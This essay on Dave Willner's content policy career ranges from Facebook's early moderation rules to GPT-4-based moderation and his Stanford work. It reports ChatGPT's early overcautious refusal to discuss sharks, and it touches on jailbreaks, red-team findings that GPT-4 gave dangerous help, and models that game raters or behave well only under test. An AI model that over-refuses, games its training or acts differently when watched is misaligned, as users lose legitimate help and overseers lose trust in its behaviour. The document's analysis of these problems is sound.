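# Dave Willner: his work on content policy at Facebook, Airbnb, OpenAI, Stanford and Zentropi

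## Writing Facebook's rules, and the later dispute over politicians (2008 to 2021)

Dave Willner has written and enforced rules about online content for most of his career. He worked at Facebook from 2008 to 2013, the last three years as head of content policy, and at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021. He was then OpenAI's first head of trust and safety from 2022 to 2023. He later held a fellowship at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and co-founded Zentropi, a company that builds AI models that sort content.

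Trust and safety is the industry's name for the teams and rules that protect an online company's users from abuse, fraud and harmful content. Content policy is the written rules for what may appear on the site. Companies tend to have a short version for the public and a far more detailed one for staff. Content moderation means deciding whether a particular item breaks the policy and acting on that decision. For example, a user reports a photo, and a moderator reviews it and removes it or leaves it up. Software can do some of this work. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories such as "breaks the rule" and "does not". A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that can read a document and respond to it in words. LLMs did not exist when Willner started, and people at Facebook made the decisions by hand.

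### From a one-page list to the Abuse Standards

Facebook hired Willner in 2008 to help users reset their passwords, and he soon moved to its original team of moderators. The team had twelve people for more than 120 million users in 2009, according to *The Impossible Job*, Vice's 2018 investigation of Facebook's moderation. The site still felt somewhat like a college network, and moderators mostly dealt with nude pictures, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords).

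Their instructions filled about a page. Willner summed them up for Type Investigations (2016) as "Child abuse, animal abuse, Hitler," along with an order to take down anything that made you feel bad in your stomach. He complained that nobody had written down why the items were there, though he didn't think they were wrong. Without those reasons, the page was no help with anything it didn't mention. He wondered why, if Facebook existed to make the world more open, it should delete Hitler or anything else.

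In 2009 Dave Willner drafted a replacement of roughly 15,000 words, the Abuse Standards, which Facebook later renamed the Implementation Standards. Charlotte Willner, who ran the international support team, worked with him on the first formal guidelines. Jud Hoffman, a lawyer who joined as global policy manager, helped turn the draft into working rules and published a shorter public version, the Community Standards. The early drafts told moderators to remove things that were mean or racist. Dave Willner came to think such words were useless as instructions, because forty recent graduates told to delete racist speech would each delete different posts. He wanted instructions based on things a moderator could see on the screen.

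For hate speech, the list had an entry for Hitler but none for attacks on Islam or France, so moderators relied on gut feeling. Willner's team eventually settled on the principle that users could attack institutions, such as countries, religions and leaders, but not people for belonging to a religion, race or country. "I hate Islam" stayed up and "I hate Muslims" came down. Under this framework, moderators had only to decide whether a post attacked an institution or people, which also settled cases that nobody at Facebook had thought of.

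The team made much the same distinction in the spring of 2010, over pages for "Everybody Draw Muhammad Day", a protest against death threats to two cartoonists. Facebook removed attacks on Muslims from the discussion but left the pages up, the New York Times reported that December in an article republished by NDTV. Pakistan and Bangladesh blocked the whole site for several days in response.

Hoffman's team had moderators check threats of violence for four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. If a post had any three, moderators removed it and, where appropriate, Facebook told the authorities.

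Rules like these are easy to apply and can produce awful results. According to 2018 training documents obtained by Vice, Facebook told moderators to leave up an antisemitic cartoon blaming Jews for the September 11 attacks, because it contained no further attack that met the definition of hate speech. Willner had left five years earlier. Until 2018, Facebook also barred attacks on women but allowed attacks on "women drivers", because drivers were not a protected group. Willner can't be held responsible for every slide in training documents he never saw, but the method was his, and the reporters found that Facebook had only slightly altered many of his original policies.

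In 2009 the rival network MySpace banned Holocaust denial, gave its moderators wide latitude to delete it and called the decision easy. Facebook declined to ban it that year. Willner tells people who prefer to rely on moderators' judgement that Facebook had tried it. When the company compared decisions that two moderators had made independently, they often differed. "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy," he told Vice. He called the alternative to relying on judgement "industrialized decision making".

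This is a strong argument for consistency, and I don't think consistency is worth much to the person looking at that cartoon.

Sarah T. Roberts, who studies moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested to Vice that a company could instead state a few strong values and build the whole platform around them. Facebook's double-blind comparison does not show whether that would have worked better.

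The December 2010 article describes how Facebook applied its rules. By then Facebook had more than 500 million members, who reported about two million items a week. Willner, aged 26, belonged to its "hate and harassment team". That October, people posted antigay messages and threats on a page for Spirit Day, an event in memory of gay teenagers who had killed themselves. Willner and his colleagues in California and Dublin closed the offending accounts. Most of the trolls had made fake profiles and linked them to each other, so the team then used software to trace the closed accounts' connections to other members. As more appeared, the team watched the page around the clock for nearly ten days and took down over 7,000 profiles.

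Most of the work was pettier. NDTV's text describes another member of the team deleting schoolyard insults ("Ronald is the biggest loser"), a job that could mean thousands of deletions a day. A moderator can't tell whether two teenagers are enemies or friends teasing each other, so Facebook settled for a simpler rule and removed a post aimed at a private individual if that person complained. Public figures had less protection. Facebook considered an 11-year-old girl in Florida a public figure because she had appeared in a band's music video, and a page mocking her was still up months after users reported it. Some comments on the page threatened violence. Facebook told the newspaper that those comments were only a few days old, and removed them after the reporter asked.

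### Twelve moderators and a photo of a kiss

In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, a talk at Harvard, Willner (2024) told two stories from his years at Facebook to argue that people do not share concepts, even ones that seem too obvious to need defining. Both stories rely on his own memory of events more than a decade earlier.

Facebook was preparing child sexual abuse images for PhotoDNA, software that recognises known images so that sites can block new copies. Twelve full-time employees, graduates of universities such as Stanford and Harvard, had handled this material for a year. When Willner's team asked them to sort it without talking to each other, they agreed about 40% of the time.

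How bad the 40% figure is depends on what counts as agreeing. If it means that all twelve people gave the same answer, a fairly careful group could get this score, because twelve people who each independently pick the usual answer 93% of the time will be unanimous on about 42% of items. If it means that any two of them matched 40% of the time, they were much worse, because on average each person can have picked the most common answer on no more than 63% of items. The number of categories matters too, since two people choosing at random between two categories would match half the time. The figure is startling on either reading, given the subject, but it can't be used to measure how reliable moderators are.

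The other story comes from Facebook's first attempt to outsource nudity moderation to India. The rule listed specific things to remove, plus anything else that was "sexually explicit". Moderators immediately began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands, because they understood the phrase differently from the people who wrote it. The catch-all was in effect a remnant of the old one-page list, and it failed for the reason Willner had given for replacing that list.

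An example from YouTube makes this more plausible. Julie Mora-Blanco, an early moderator there, told Type Investigations about a video of two boys fighting in a ring of students. YouTube prohibited videos of minors fighting for entertainment. Its moderators in India left the video up because they thought the boys were adults, while Mora-Blanco, in California, saw children and thought the video clearly broke the rule. The rule was fairly precise, but the moderators still disagreed about the boys' ages. More careful drafting would have resolved the problem with the kissing photos, but it's hard to see how it could have prevented this disagreement.

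### Airbnb

Willner left Facebook in 2013, consulted for several start-ups, and joined the home-rental company Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team. He later took on quality and training for its trust staff too, according to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. He has said little about the rules he wrote there. According to the Willner talk, people in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average, so new people constantly had to learn the rules.

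He left in 2021. The Verge has reported that he was also head of trust and safety at Otter, a childcare start-up. Neither Stanford's biography nor the one published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center mentions that job. Both are brief, so The Verge may still be right, but he would have had to hold the job in the short gap before he started consulting for OpenAI or while he was consulting there.

### The exemption for politicians

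In September 2019, while Willner was at Airbnb, Facebook announced that politicians could say things on its site that other users could not. He objected, and former and current colleagues argued back.

The policy had grown out of the 2016 US election. Facebook's employees were divided over Donald Trump's statements about Muslim immigrants and his proposed travel ban, which several thought broke the hate speech rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, weighed in, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Confirms Its Standards Don't Apply to Politicians*, a digest of press reports. That October the company formalised a "newsworthiness exemption", which let it leave up a post that broke the rules if the public interest in seeing it outweighed the risk of harm.

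Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had become Facebook's head of global affairs, extended this on 24 September 2019, so that Facebook would treat what politicians said as newsworthy "as a general rule". In *Facebook’s new policy gives politicians free rein to spread misinformation, inflame tensions*, the civil rights advocate Vanita Gupta identified the important change, which was that the company would now presume a public interest it previously had to weigh.

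Subramaniam Vincent quotes Clegg's reasons at length in *The Ethics of Facebook’s Justifications to Exempt Hate and Lies by Politicians*. Clegg did not think a private company should become "a self-appointed referee for everything that politicians say". He thought voters in an open democracy should judge that for themselves. He compared Facebook's job to keeping a tennis court flat and the net at the right height, and leaving the playing to the players. Facebook would still act against speech that could lead to real-world violence. It did not send politicians' own statements to its outside fact-checkers, but if a politician shared something the checkers had already debunked, Facebook would show it to fewer people, attach the checkers' information and refuse to run it as an advertisement.

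Willner called the policy cowardice. He wrote that it was "foolish, wrong, and a significant betrayal of the original democratizing ideals of Facebook", as quoted in ETCentric's *Facebook Pressured Over Fact-Checking and Hate Speech* (2019). His main argument was that if Facebook bans hate speech because it can get people hurt, a speaker with a large following and the authority of office is a poor candidate for an exemption. He also objected to making politicians a privileged class of user.

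Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive, defended the policy by arguing that what politicians say is newsworthy in a way that an ordinary user's post is not. Paul Jeffries, who also took part in the argument, said that Facebook had a single rule for everybody but evaluated it differently for politicians because the facts about them were different.

Jeffries has a point about the 2016 version. A test that weighs public interest against harm can treat a senator and a plumber differently without being unfair to either. His argument fits the 2019 version less well, since a presumption based on someone's job is a rule about who they are. Willner's argument also holds within the single rule, because holding office makes a hateful post more newsworthy but probably also more harmful. Clegg's policy automatically accounted for the added newsworthiness of politicians' posts but not for any added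 harm.

Bosworth's argument is harder to dismiss, partly because Willner had once taken a similar position. In June 2009 a video of the killing of Neda Agha-Soltan, an Iranian protester, spread across Facebook, and the company left it up. Willner told Vice that the episode made clear to him what the site was for. So he accepted that some disturbing material should stay up because people need to see it. But the video exposed violence against a protester, while the 2019 policy protected people who held power or were seeking it.

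The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suggested a way to serve the public interest without an exemption. Facebook could penalise a politician's hateful post and publicly document the penalty, so voters would learn both what the politician said and that it broke the rules. EFF also doubted that Facebook was staying out of politics, since it already banned elected officials from parties such as Hezbollah and Hamas. Vincent criticised Clegg's faith in voters, arguing that judging takes time and that social media feeds encourage people to react fast and share. He also noticed a loophole. A politician who shared a debunked article would get a correction, but one who typed out the same claim would not.

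None of this settles what Facebook should do about an elected leader who breaks its rules every week and has millions of supporters. By 2020 Willner himself conceded that the company had "no good options". That is a much milder criticism than cowardice. It is less clear what cowardice means when every option is bad, because the word implies that the company was afraid to take a better one.

The automatic exemption lasted less than two years. Political Wire's *Facebook to End Exception Made for Politicians* (2021) quotes a June 2021 Washington Post report that Facebook would end it for politicians who broke the hate speech rules. Facebook announced that it would keep the newsworthiness test but no longer presume that politicians pass it, which roughly restored its 2016 policy. Politicians remained exempt from fact-checking.

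In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its hate speech rules for everyone. The changes made the fact-checking exemption for American politicians unnecessary and allowed ordinary users to post some of the things Willner had objected to letting politicians say.

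## Head of trust and safety at OpenAI (2022 to 2023)

Willner started at OpenAI as a consultant after leaving Airbnb in 2021 and then became its first head of trust and safety, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. He took the post in February 2022, when most people had never heard of OpenAI, and held it for about seventeen months.

OpenAI released three well-known products in that time. DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, went to a limited group of users in April 2022. By 18 May they had made more than 3 million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The company was also improving its text filters and letting in up to 1,000 more people a week. The chatbot ChatGPT followed in November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within nine weeks. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable language model, which it then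 put into ChatGPT.

### What the job involved

OpenAI has said that it relied on its trust and safety team for "the processes and capabilities to prevent misuse and abuse of AI technologies", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The credits of the GPT-4 technical report are more specific about Willner's role. They name him as trust and safety lead for the model's deployment and list him among the people who worked on policy, on monitoring and response, and on the system card, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them (OpenAI, 2023).

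The report names 15 people in its three trust and safety lists (policy, monitoring and engineering). The lists cover only one model, so the whole team may have been larger. Still, the count is close to the twelve moderators Facebook had in 2009.

A team that small can't read everything, so much of the work went into software. In August 2022 the company released a free tool for developers to check text for sexual, hateful or violent content or promotion of self-harm, as OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) explains. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports that the company also paid an outside firm to scan DALL-E images before users saw them.

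In 2023 Willner discussed the job on a podcast from the Integrity Institute, a group for trust and safety workers, alongside Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sahar Massachi, the institute's director, was a guest host and summarised the conversation in the institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* He thought the two men did much the same work as their counterparts at social networks. They made tradeoffs, checked quality and planned for users who would try to get around the rules. They looked at the text that people and models produced, but found it more useful to think about bad behaviour and the people behind it.

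Some of the work was mundane. Massachi gives the example of moderating DALL-E on its launch day "so it doesn't show penises". The guests also talked about a popular meme that draws a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask stands for the friendly manner that companies add in the later stages of training, and the joke is that nobody really knows what is underneath. According to the show notes, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, they also discussed why the "T&S" of trust and safety sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness".

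This was a friendly interview. The main host, Alice Hunsberger, ran trust and safety at the dating app Grindr and had been one of GPT-4's outside testers. The interview is useful for understanding how Willner and Markov saw their work, but less useful for judging how well they did it.

### Arguing with the model

Willner was more precise the following year, when he told his Harvard audience that much of what the social networks had learned also applied to AI because "content is content." An image model can't make a picture that a person with Photoshop couldn't, he said, and people had been uploading pictures of everything for years. His main exception was red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something it shouldn't.

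A red-teamer tests a model by talking to it, whereas someone evading Facebook's rules has to get a post past a moderator or a filter. If the model refuses, the tester can rephrase the request, invent a story around it or keep pushing. Willner described the process as trying to convince or bully a robot. Testing single messages will miss many of these attempts, because each message may look harmless by itself.

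OpenAI recruited about 50 outsiders, who spent months testing GPT-4. Ross Andersen described the results in his Atlantic profile of the company, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023). The model could explain how to make explosives in a home laboratory and help choose a skyscraper to attack. It also wrote erotica about child exploitation and persuasive arguments for persecuting an ethnic group.

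The testers couldn't try every harmful request, so they worked by category. Willner told Andersen that if GPT-4 was "good enough at chemistry to make meth," which it was, he didn't need anyone to spend much energy on heroin.

This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, since similar tasks need similar knowledge, but it is a worse way to check that a fix has worked. After training, a model may refuse the question about meth and still answer the one about heroin, or answer the original question when it is reworded. Users soon found such wordings, known as jailbreaks, for ChatGPT. Semafor mentions a Vice reporter who used one to make ChatGPT describe sex acts involving children. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4 and that it therefore also needed to monitor for abuse after release, which was part of Willner's job.

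Willner also told Andersen that the early model "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror". If a user was thinking about self-harm, it could encourage them. This problem has no close equivalent in moderating Facebook posts, where the company decides whether to leave up what users have written, because OpenAI's own product was developing the user's bad idea. OpenAI reduced the problem by having hundreds of people rate the model's answers and using the ratings to steer it towards safer ones.

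### Why ChatGPT wouldn't talk about sharks

Steering can also go too far. Willner recalled that when ChatGPT first launched, it refused to give people facts about sharks and, he joked, bears. OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to help anyone plan an attack or to describe violence graphically, so it had taught the model that violence was bad. The model applied this too broadly.

He told the story in a few sentences, but a model could learn to refuse a question about how a shark hunts from the way it is trained. The trainers collect requests that involve violence, pair them with refusals, and train the model until it refuses such requests. Their concern is people getting hurt, but the model learns only from the examples, and the shark question shares many of their features, including attacks, blood, biting and killing. Unless the trainers also include plenty of harmless questions with those features,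 each paired with a proper answer, the training does little to teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of question.

So the category was too broad for its purpose. Facebook had made a similar mistake with the term "sexually explicit", which led moderators in India to take down photos of people kissing. Facebook's policy team could rewrite its rule and send it out again, but OpenAI had to change what the model had already learned. Willner later used the shark story to argue more broadly that training AI to behave well depends on classifying content well.

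A narrower rule also carries a risk, because a model that answers every factual question will answer those from people planning to hurt someone. Refusing to discuss sharks is silly but does little damage, so it was reasonable for a company unsure where to draw the line to start out too strict. That strictness is harder to excuse when the refused question is about domestic violence or a war, where people may badly need an answer.

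### GPT-4 as a moderator

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 from August 2022, seven months before the public did. Early on, Willner and some of the engineers tried using it for content moderation. They gave the model a policy written in ordinary language and told it to apply the policy to some content, then compared its answers with Willner's own decisions. When the two disagreed, they could ask the model for its reasons, look for the wording that had caused the disagreement and revise the policy. Willner said that within a week or two, the model's decisions were more than 90% consistent with his.

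This was a new way to automate moderation. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of past decisions by moderators, including their mistakes, and needs new examples and more training whenever the policy changes. GPT-4 read the policy each time it made a decision, so Willner could change the result by editing a sentence of the policy. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Semafor that GPT-3 hadn't been powerful enough to do this reliably.

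The 90% agreement in the OpenAI experiment and the 40% agreement among Facebook's twelve reviewers measure different things. Facebook compared its reviewers with each other, while OpenAI compared the model with one reference judge, Willner, and the team could keep editing the policy until the model agreed with him. The result doesn't show whether a second expert would have agreed with either of them.

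Willner did not cite a published test set for the figure, which means little unless we know what was in the sample. If nine items in ten were harmless, a program that approved everything would match him 90% of the time without catching a single violation. If half the items broke the rules, that program would match him only 50% of the time, and 90% would be a real achievement. The score would also probably be too high if the team measured agreement on the items it had used to improve the policy rather than on fresh ones.

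Willner's own judgments, which served as the reference, could also change. He said that one of the systems he worked with had once defended a label he thought was wrong, and that its answer followed the policy text more closely than his own reasoning did, so he changed his mind. This reflects well on the system, but it means that agreement can rise because the human adopts the system's label.

The experiment still has value. Willner had spent years trying to write rules that would lead other people to the decisions he intended, and comparing the results with the author's own decisions is a fair way to test whether rules do that. Getting a machine to follow written rules within two weeks was remarkable in 2022. But the experiment is a much weaker measure of accuracy, and even if the result held up in general use, 10% is a lot of disagreement. Facebook was getting two million reports a week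 in 2010, and at that volume Willner would have disagreed with up to 200,000 decisions a week.

### OpenAI publishes the method

OpenAI described the approach publicly in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* on 15 August 2023, a few weeks after Willner stepped down. Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone wrote the post and thanked Willner and Markov in the acknowledgements.

The method was much the same as in the 2022 experiment. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing their answers. The experts use the disagreements to clarify the policy and repeat the process until they are satisfied. A company with a lot of content can then use GPT-4's decisions to train a much smaller model.

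Search Engine Journal reproduced an example from the post. A human reviewer had put an item in category K3, for promoting non-violent harm, while GPT-4 classified it as not breaking the policy on illicit behaviour. The model's explanation showed the reviewer where the policy was unclear. In a disagreement like this, the human may well be right, but the policy's wording may still need fixing.

OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time needed to develop and change a policy from months to hours. It also expected more consistent labels and less psychological strain on moderators. Semafor noted that Time had found OpenAI paid workers in Kenya to label descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide, and that some said the work had traumatised them. Semafor suggested that Time's article may have encouraged OpenAI to take most people out of moderation. The article can't have prompted the first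 experiment, though, because it was published in January 2023 and Willner was already testing GPT-4 in August 2022.

The claim about speed is believable if it refers to labelling examples and testing new wording. Deciding what the rule should be can still take months, especially when people disagree about it. Semafor reported that OpenAI found GPT-4 did better than moderators with light training but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI also warned in the post that the model could have picked up biases in training and that people would have to check its results.

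*OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*, from the technology blog Techdirt, found the announcement too trusting and some of its claims questionable. Techdirt accepted that AI had a role in moderation but objected to the idea that AI would solve the problem. That May, Techdirt had released a browser game about moderation in which an AI assistant helps the player but makes mistakes.

The comparison with lightly trained moderators was probably the most important finding for large platforms, which rely on outsourced staff who often leave within a year. OpenAI kept developing the idea and in 2025 released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that classifies content according to a policy the user supplies.

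### Leaving OpenAI

Willner announced his departure on LinkedIn in July 2023. In a passage quoted by TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*, he wrote that OpenAI was in "a high-intensity phase in its development — and so are our kids". Over the previous few months, he had realized that he would have to put either the job or his family first. He planned to spend the summer teaching his children to swim and ride their bikes, and also wanted to help smaller companies and people early in their careers.

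Willner decided to leave after attending TrustCon, a conference for people in his field, according to The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*. He knew the choice would seem odd to many people, but in the end he found it easy. People in jobs like his seldom gave such a reason in public, and he hoped his post would help "normalize it".

OpenAI called his work "foundational", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). He would continue to advise the company until the end of the year, while Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, managed the team in the interim. OpenAI was looking to replace him with a "technically-skilled lead" who would concentrate on designing and building safety systems. It may have wanted more of an engineer than Willner, whose background was in writing policy. This would also be a natural requirement for a company that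 had just taught a language model to apply its policies.

The week before Willner left, news came out that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI's handling of personal data and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people had harmed them. The week he left, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on security, research into discrimination and watermarks for AI-generated content. The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down* noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meeting White House officials as news of Willner's departure broke.

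Several outlets mentioned these events alongside the resignation, but none of the reports offers evidence that the inquiry, the commitments or a disagreement inside OpenAI led Willner to leave. TheWrap noted that his post didn't mention the FTC. Willner said he left because of his family and the work he wanted to do next.

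## The Stanford fellowship and his case for moderation by AI

After leaving OpenAI, Willner became a non-resident fellow in the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran Facebook's civic integrity team from 2015 to 2021, held the same fellowship. Willner has called the overlap more or less a coincidence, and said they were already thinking along very similar lines. They spent the fellowship working out how to moderate content with LLMs and began training smaller models to do it. Willner also advised start-ups and sat on the Institute for Security and Technology's trust and safety advisory group and the advisory council of Aspen Digital's AI elections project.

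The fellows first gave practical advice in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024). They called LLMs the greatest change to moderation in at least a decade, but found them brittle and too expensive and slow for live decisions. A model tended to lose track of long instructions. If a hate speech policy didn't list the protected groups, the model might leave out gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. The order of categories also mattered because the model tended to stop at the first one that fit, so the fellows advised putting child sexual abuse material before sexual content in general.

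Willner made the broader case at Harvard on 20 March 2024, arguing that platforms moderate badly mainly because they are bad at sorting content, and less because of greed or bad values. In his view, people sort poorly and older software copies their decisions. An LLM can read the rule itself, so it should do better than either.

### Is sorting really the problem?

Iyer (2024) published a lightly edited text of the talk in *Transcript*. Willner compared the public argument about Facebook to the problem of evil in theology. If Mark Zuckerberg is good and fully controls Facebook, why do bad things happen to people there? Willner answered that Zuckerberg is very far from omnipotent, while the usual answers are that he is indifferent, greedy or malicious. Willner thought people argue about a platform's values because everyone has values and few people know much about sorting.

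He gave reclaimed slurs as an example. It's easy to agree that members of a group may use a slur the group has reclaimed, but to apply that rule a moderator has to know who is speaking, to whom and in what context. Another example was the row over breastfeeding photos on Facebook in 2009 and 2010. Willner found the policy question uninteresting, and the hard part was getting moderators to distinguish breastfeeding consistently from other nudity with a baby in the picture.

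The slurs support his claim about sorting but pose a problem for his solution. Like the moderator, an LLM that sees only the post lacks information about the speaker. In their sample policy, Willner and Chakrabarti avoided the problem by excluding reclaimed slurs from the definition of a slur, arguing that these words now typically have a positive or neutral meaning. The policy could therefore miss an outsider's use of one as an insult.

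The example of breastfeeding photos supports his case less. Moderators can't sort the photos consistently until someone decides how much of a breast may show and whether the baby must be feeding at that moment. These are small questions of values, and mothers may well disagree about them with people who dislike nudity.

*Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, a response to the talk in Just Security, put more of the blame on the companies. It said they could have employed moderators directly, paid them better and offered them healthcare and careers, but had shirked this for 15 years. When asked about this sort of criticism at Harvard, Willner agreed that there should probably have been more investment, but he didn't think any amount of spending on the older technology would have produced a result people loved.

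His best evidence is the Facebook test with 40% agreement, because those reviewers were experienced employees rather than cheap outsourced labour. But turnover is one of his explanations for bad sorting, and low pay is one reason people leave, so a company can be bad at sorting partly because it is unwilling to pay for it.

His emphasis had shifted by January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had made sexualised images of real people. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) described building a classifier for such requests in about an hour. It did well on real examples from X, though he hadn't tried it on a second dataset. Platforms that still didn't prevent this harm, he wrote, had "decided not to". This is consistent with the Harvard talk, because he thought the technical obstacle had since gone, but he now blamed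 at least some bad moderation on the companies' choices.

### People, older software and models that read

Willner's case against human moderators starts with how much policy they can remember. He thought they could work from perhaps five or six pages. A longer hate speech policy might be more accurate, but hardly anyone can apply a hundred pages to a thousand posts a day while the text keeps changing.

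Some decisions also require knowledge of the world. In 2016 Facebook was criticised for removing the "napalm girl" photograph, a Pulitzer-winning picture of a naked child fleeing an attack in Vietnam. A rule that such pictures should stay up is easy to write, but every moderator then has to recognise them, and the pixels alone don't show whether a picture is art.

The work is also dull, which Willner thought people overlooked when discussing the trauma. Most items break no rule, and he compared the job to watching white noise on a television in case something meaningful appeared. Moderators read the rules, form a rough idea of them and rely on that idea until they get into trouble. Many have left by the time they become good at the job, as happened at Airbnb.

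He described older classifiers as mathematical simulations of these people. Such a program might rate a post 95% likely to break a rule because it resembles earlier violations, but it can't identify which part of the policy the post breaks.

That description underrates the software. Suppose moderators make the right decision 80% of the time and their mistakes are random. A majority vote of five would be right about 94% of the time, and a classifier trained on many similar posts can benefit in a similar way. But it can't average out mistakes that most of the moderators share, such as those they made with the kissing photos in India.

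An LLM can take in hundreds of pages, doesn't get bored, and can record a reason for each decision. Willner said much of policy writing had been "basically astrology" about how moderators would react to the words. With an LLM, a policy writer could try two versions of a rule on the same posts and compare the results. He suspected LLMs would eventually outperform even people at their best. He was certain they would outperform people under actual working conditions, though he didn't consider that a very high target.

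However, a model may not follow the rule it is given. Willner acknowledged in 2026 that even leading models tend to classify content in line with their own safety training. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes another weakness, reported at a Stanford conference where Willner gave a keynote. Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues tested whether models could tell hateful speech from posts that quote it to argue against it. The models, including the latest commercial ones, typically failed in at least 15 to 20% of cases. Such errors are serious because they could lead a platform to silence people who are responding to abuse. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the errors substantially.

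### The link to AI alignment

Willner thought the same difficulties affected alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He was referring to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a prompt and raters mark which are better. The developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first so that its answers score higher. The raters are people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model as the rater, often one that follows written principles.

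Either way, someone or something has to sort the answers into better and worse. If the raters misread a principle or interpret it differently, training passes their errors on to the model. Willner's example was ChatGPT's early refusal to discuss sharks. He suspected that poor classification was also why Google's Gemini had recently drawn racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, though he was judging from outside the company. Companies also check what users ask and what the model answers, which is content moderation in the ordinary sense.

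The comparison works well for rules about harmful content but less well for alignment as a whole. Willner described the training as choosing good examples and getting the model to "ape" them, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns directly from sample answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and some may score well for reasons nobody intended, such as sounding confident. Even careful raters can miss these, because the model tries many answers and training reinforces any that the raters mistakenly score well. And when a model learns mathematics from answers that a program can check, there may be no content policy to misread.

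Better classification also can't show how a model will behave in situations that its training didn't cover. It would probably have prevented the shark mistake, but it would help much less against a model that behaves well only when tested.

### Objections from Harvard and elsewhere

A law professor from the University of Toronto challenged the division between choosing values and applying them. He argued that applying a broad rule to a real case is also a value judgment, and that often there is no correct answer. A court settles the matter for a time, and people accept the result if they think the process is legitimate. He asked why they should accept a model's decision.

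"You're totally right about legitimacy," Willner replied. He agreed that values and implementation aren't fully separate, but maintained that people can be better or worse at carrying out instructions. He said that platforms' published rules are basically PR, and suggested that AI might help gather the public's views on what the detailed internal rules should say, though this wasn't his area. He didn't think legal procedures could handle the number of decisions a platform makes.

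That answers the point about scale but not the professor's question. A detailed policy moves value judgments from thousands of moderators to the few people who write it. The decisions may become more consistent, but it then matters more who chose the writers and how a user can challenge them.

The audience also asked about models inventing things. Willner's remedy was to give the model the policy with every decision, so that it works from the text and not from memory, and to store the reason it gives. He admitted that this was helpful but not perfect. He didn't care whether the model was truly reasoning, since its "reason-shaped answers" helped him find and fix bad wording. That is enough for a policy writer, but a user whose post has disappeared needs to know why the model removed it, and a plausible explanation written afterwards may not give the actual cause. Willner responded that human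 moderators often can't recall their reasons either.

On bias, he argued that a model's faults at least stay the same long enough for engineers to study them, whereas the group of moderators changes every few months and brings new biases each time. But a stable bias also keeps harming the same people until someone corrects it. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties organisation, described another drawback in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview about a report she wrote, for which ECNL (2025) consulted Willner among others. Because few companies build large models, she said, one company's mistake can spread to every platform that uses its model. If Meta's model treated pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, other platforms that adopted it might remove them too.

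Willner expected job losses, particularly at outsourcing firms, but he wasn't convinced that this was bad in itself if the jobs were dangerous. He compared efforts to improve moderators' conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the work. He thought new jobs would appear in overseeing the systems, but gave no reason to expect that the people who lost the old jobs would get them. Just Security also pointed out that using an LLM doesn't remove people from the work entirely, citing OpenAI's labellers in Kenya.

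He was more hopeful about small languages. He estimated that decent round-the-clock coverage takes at least 21 people working 40 hours a week, which puts five on duty at a time. Few companies will pay for that for a language with little content. He said a model could cover many such languages, but only if developers deliberately trained it to. In 2026 he still listed performance across languages as hard to test and confirm.

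Another questioner proposed returning to many small communities with their own rules. Federated networks such as Mastodon, where independently run servers connect to each other, work somewhat like this. Willner thought LLMs could help by making each server easier to moderate. But separate communities mainly help people avoid content they don't want to see, which is no help to a woman whose former partner has posted intimate pictures of her on a server whose owner doesn't care. For harms like that, which he considered among the worst online, he saw no great answer without a central authority.

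### Five years, or sooner

Asked when a company could hand moderation over to AI, Willner said that start-ups could already moderate text fairly well, if the customer was flexible about what counted as "cheap". He expected bureaucracies to be the main obstacle. He gave five years as his estimate, partly because he had no idea what the world would look like after that. He still wanted people to oversee the systems, but he couldn't name any category of decision that a machine should never make. He thought the choice depended on which method gave better results for the people affected.

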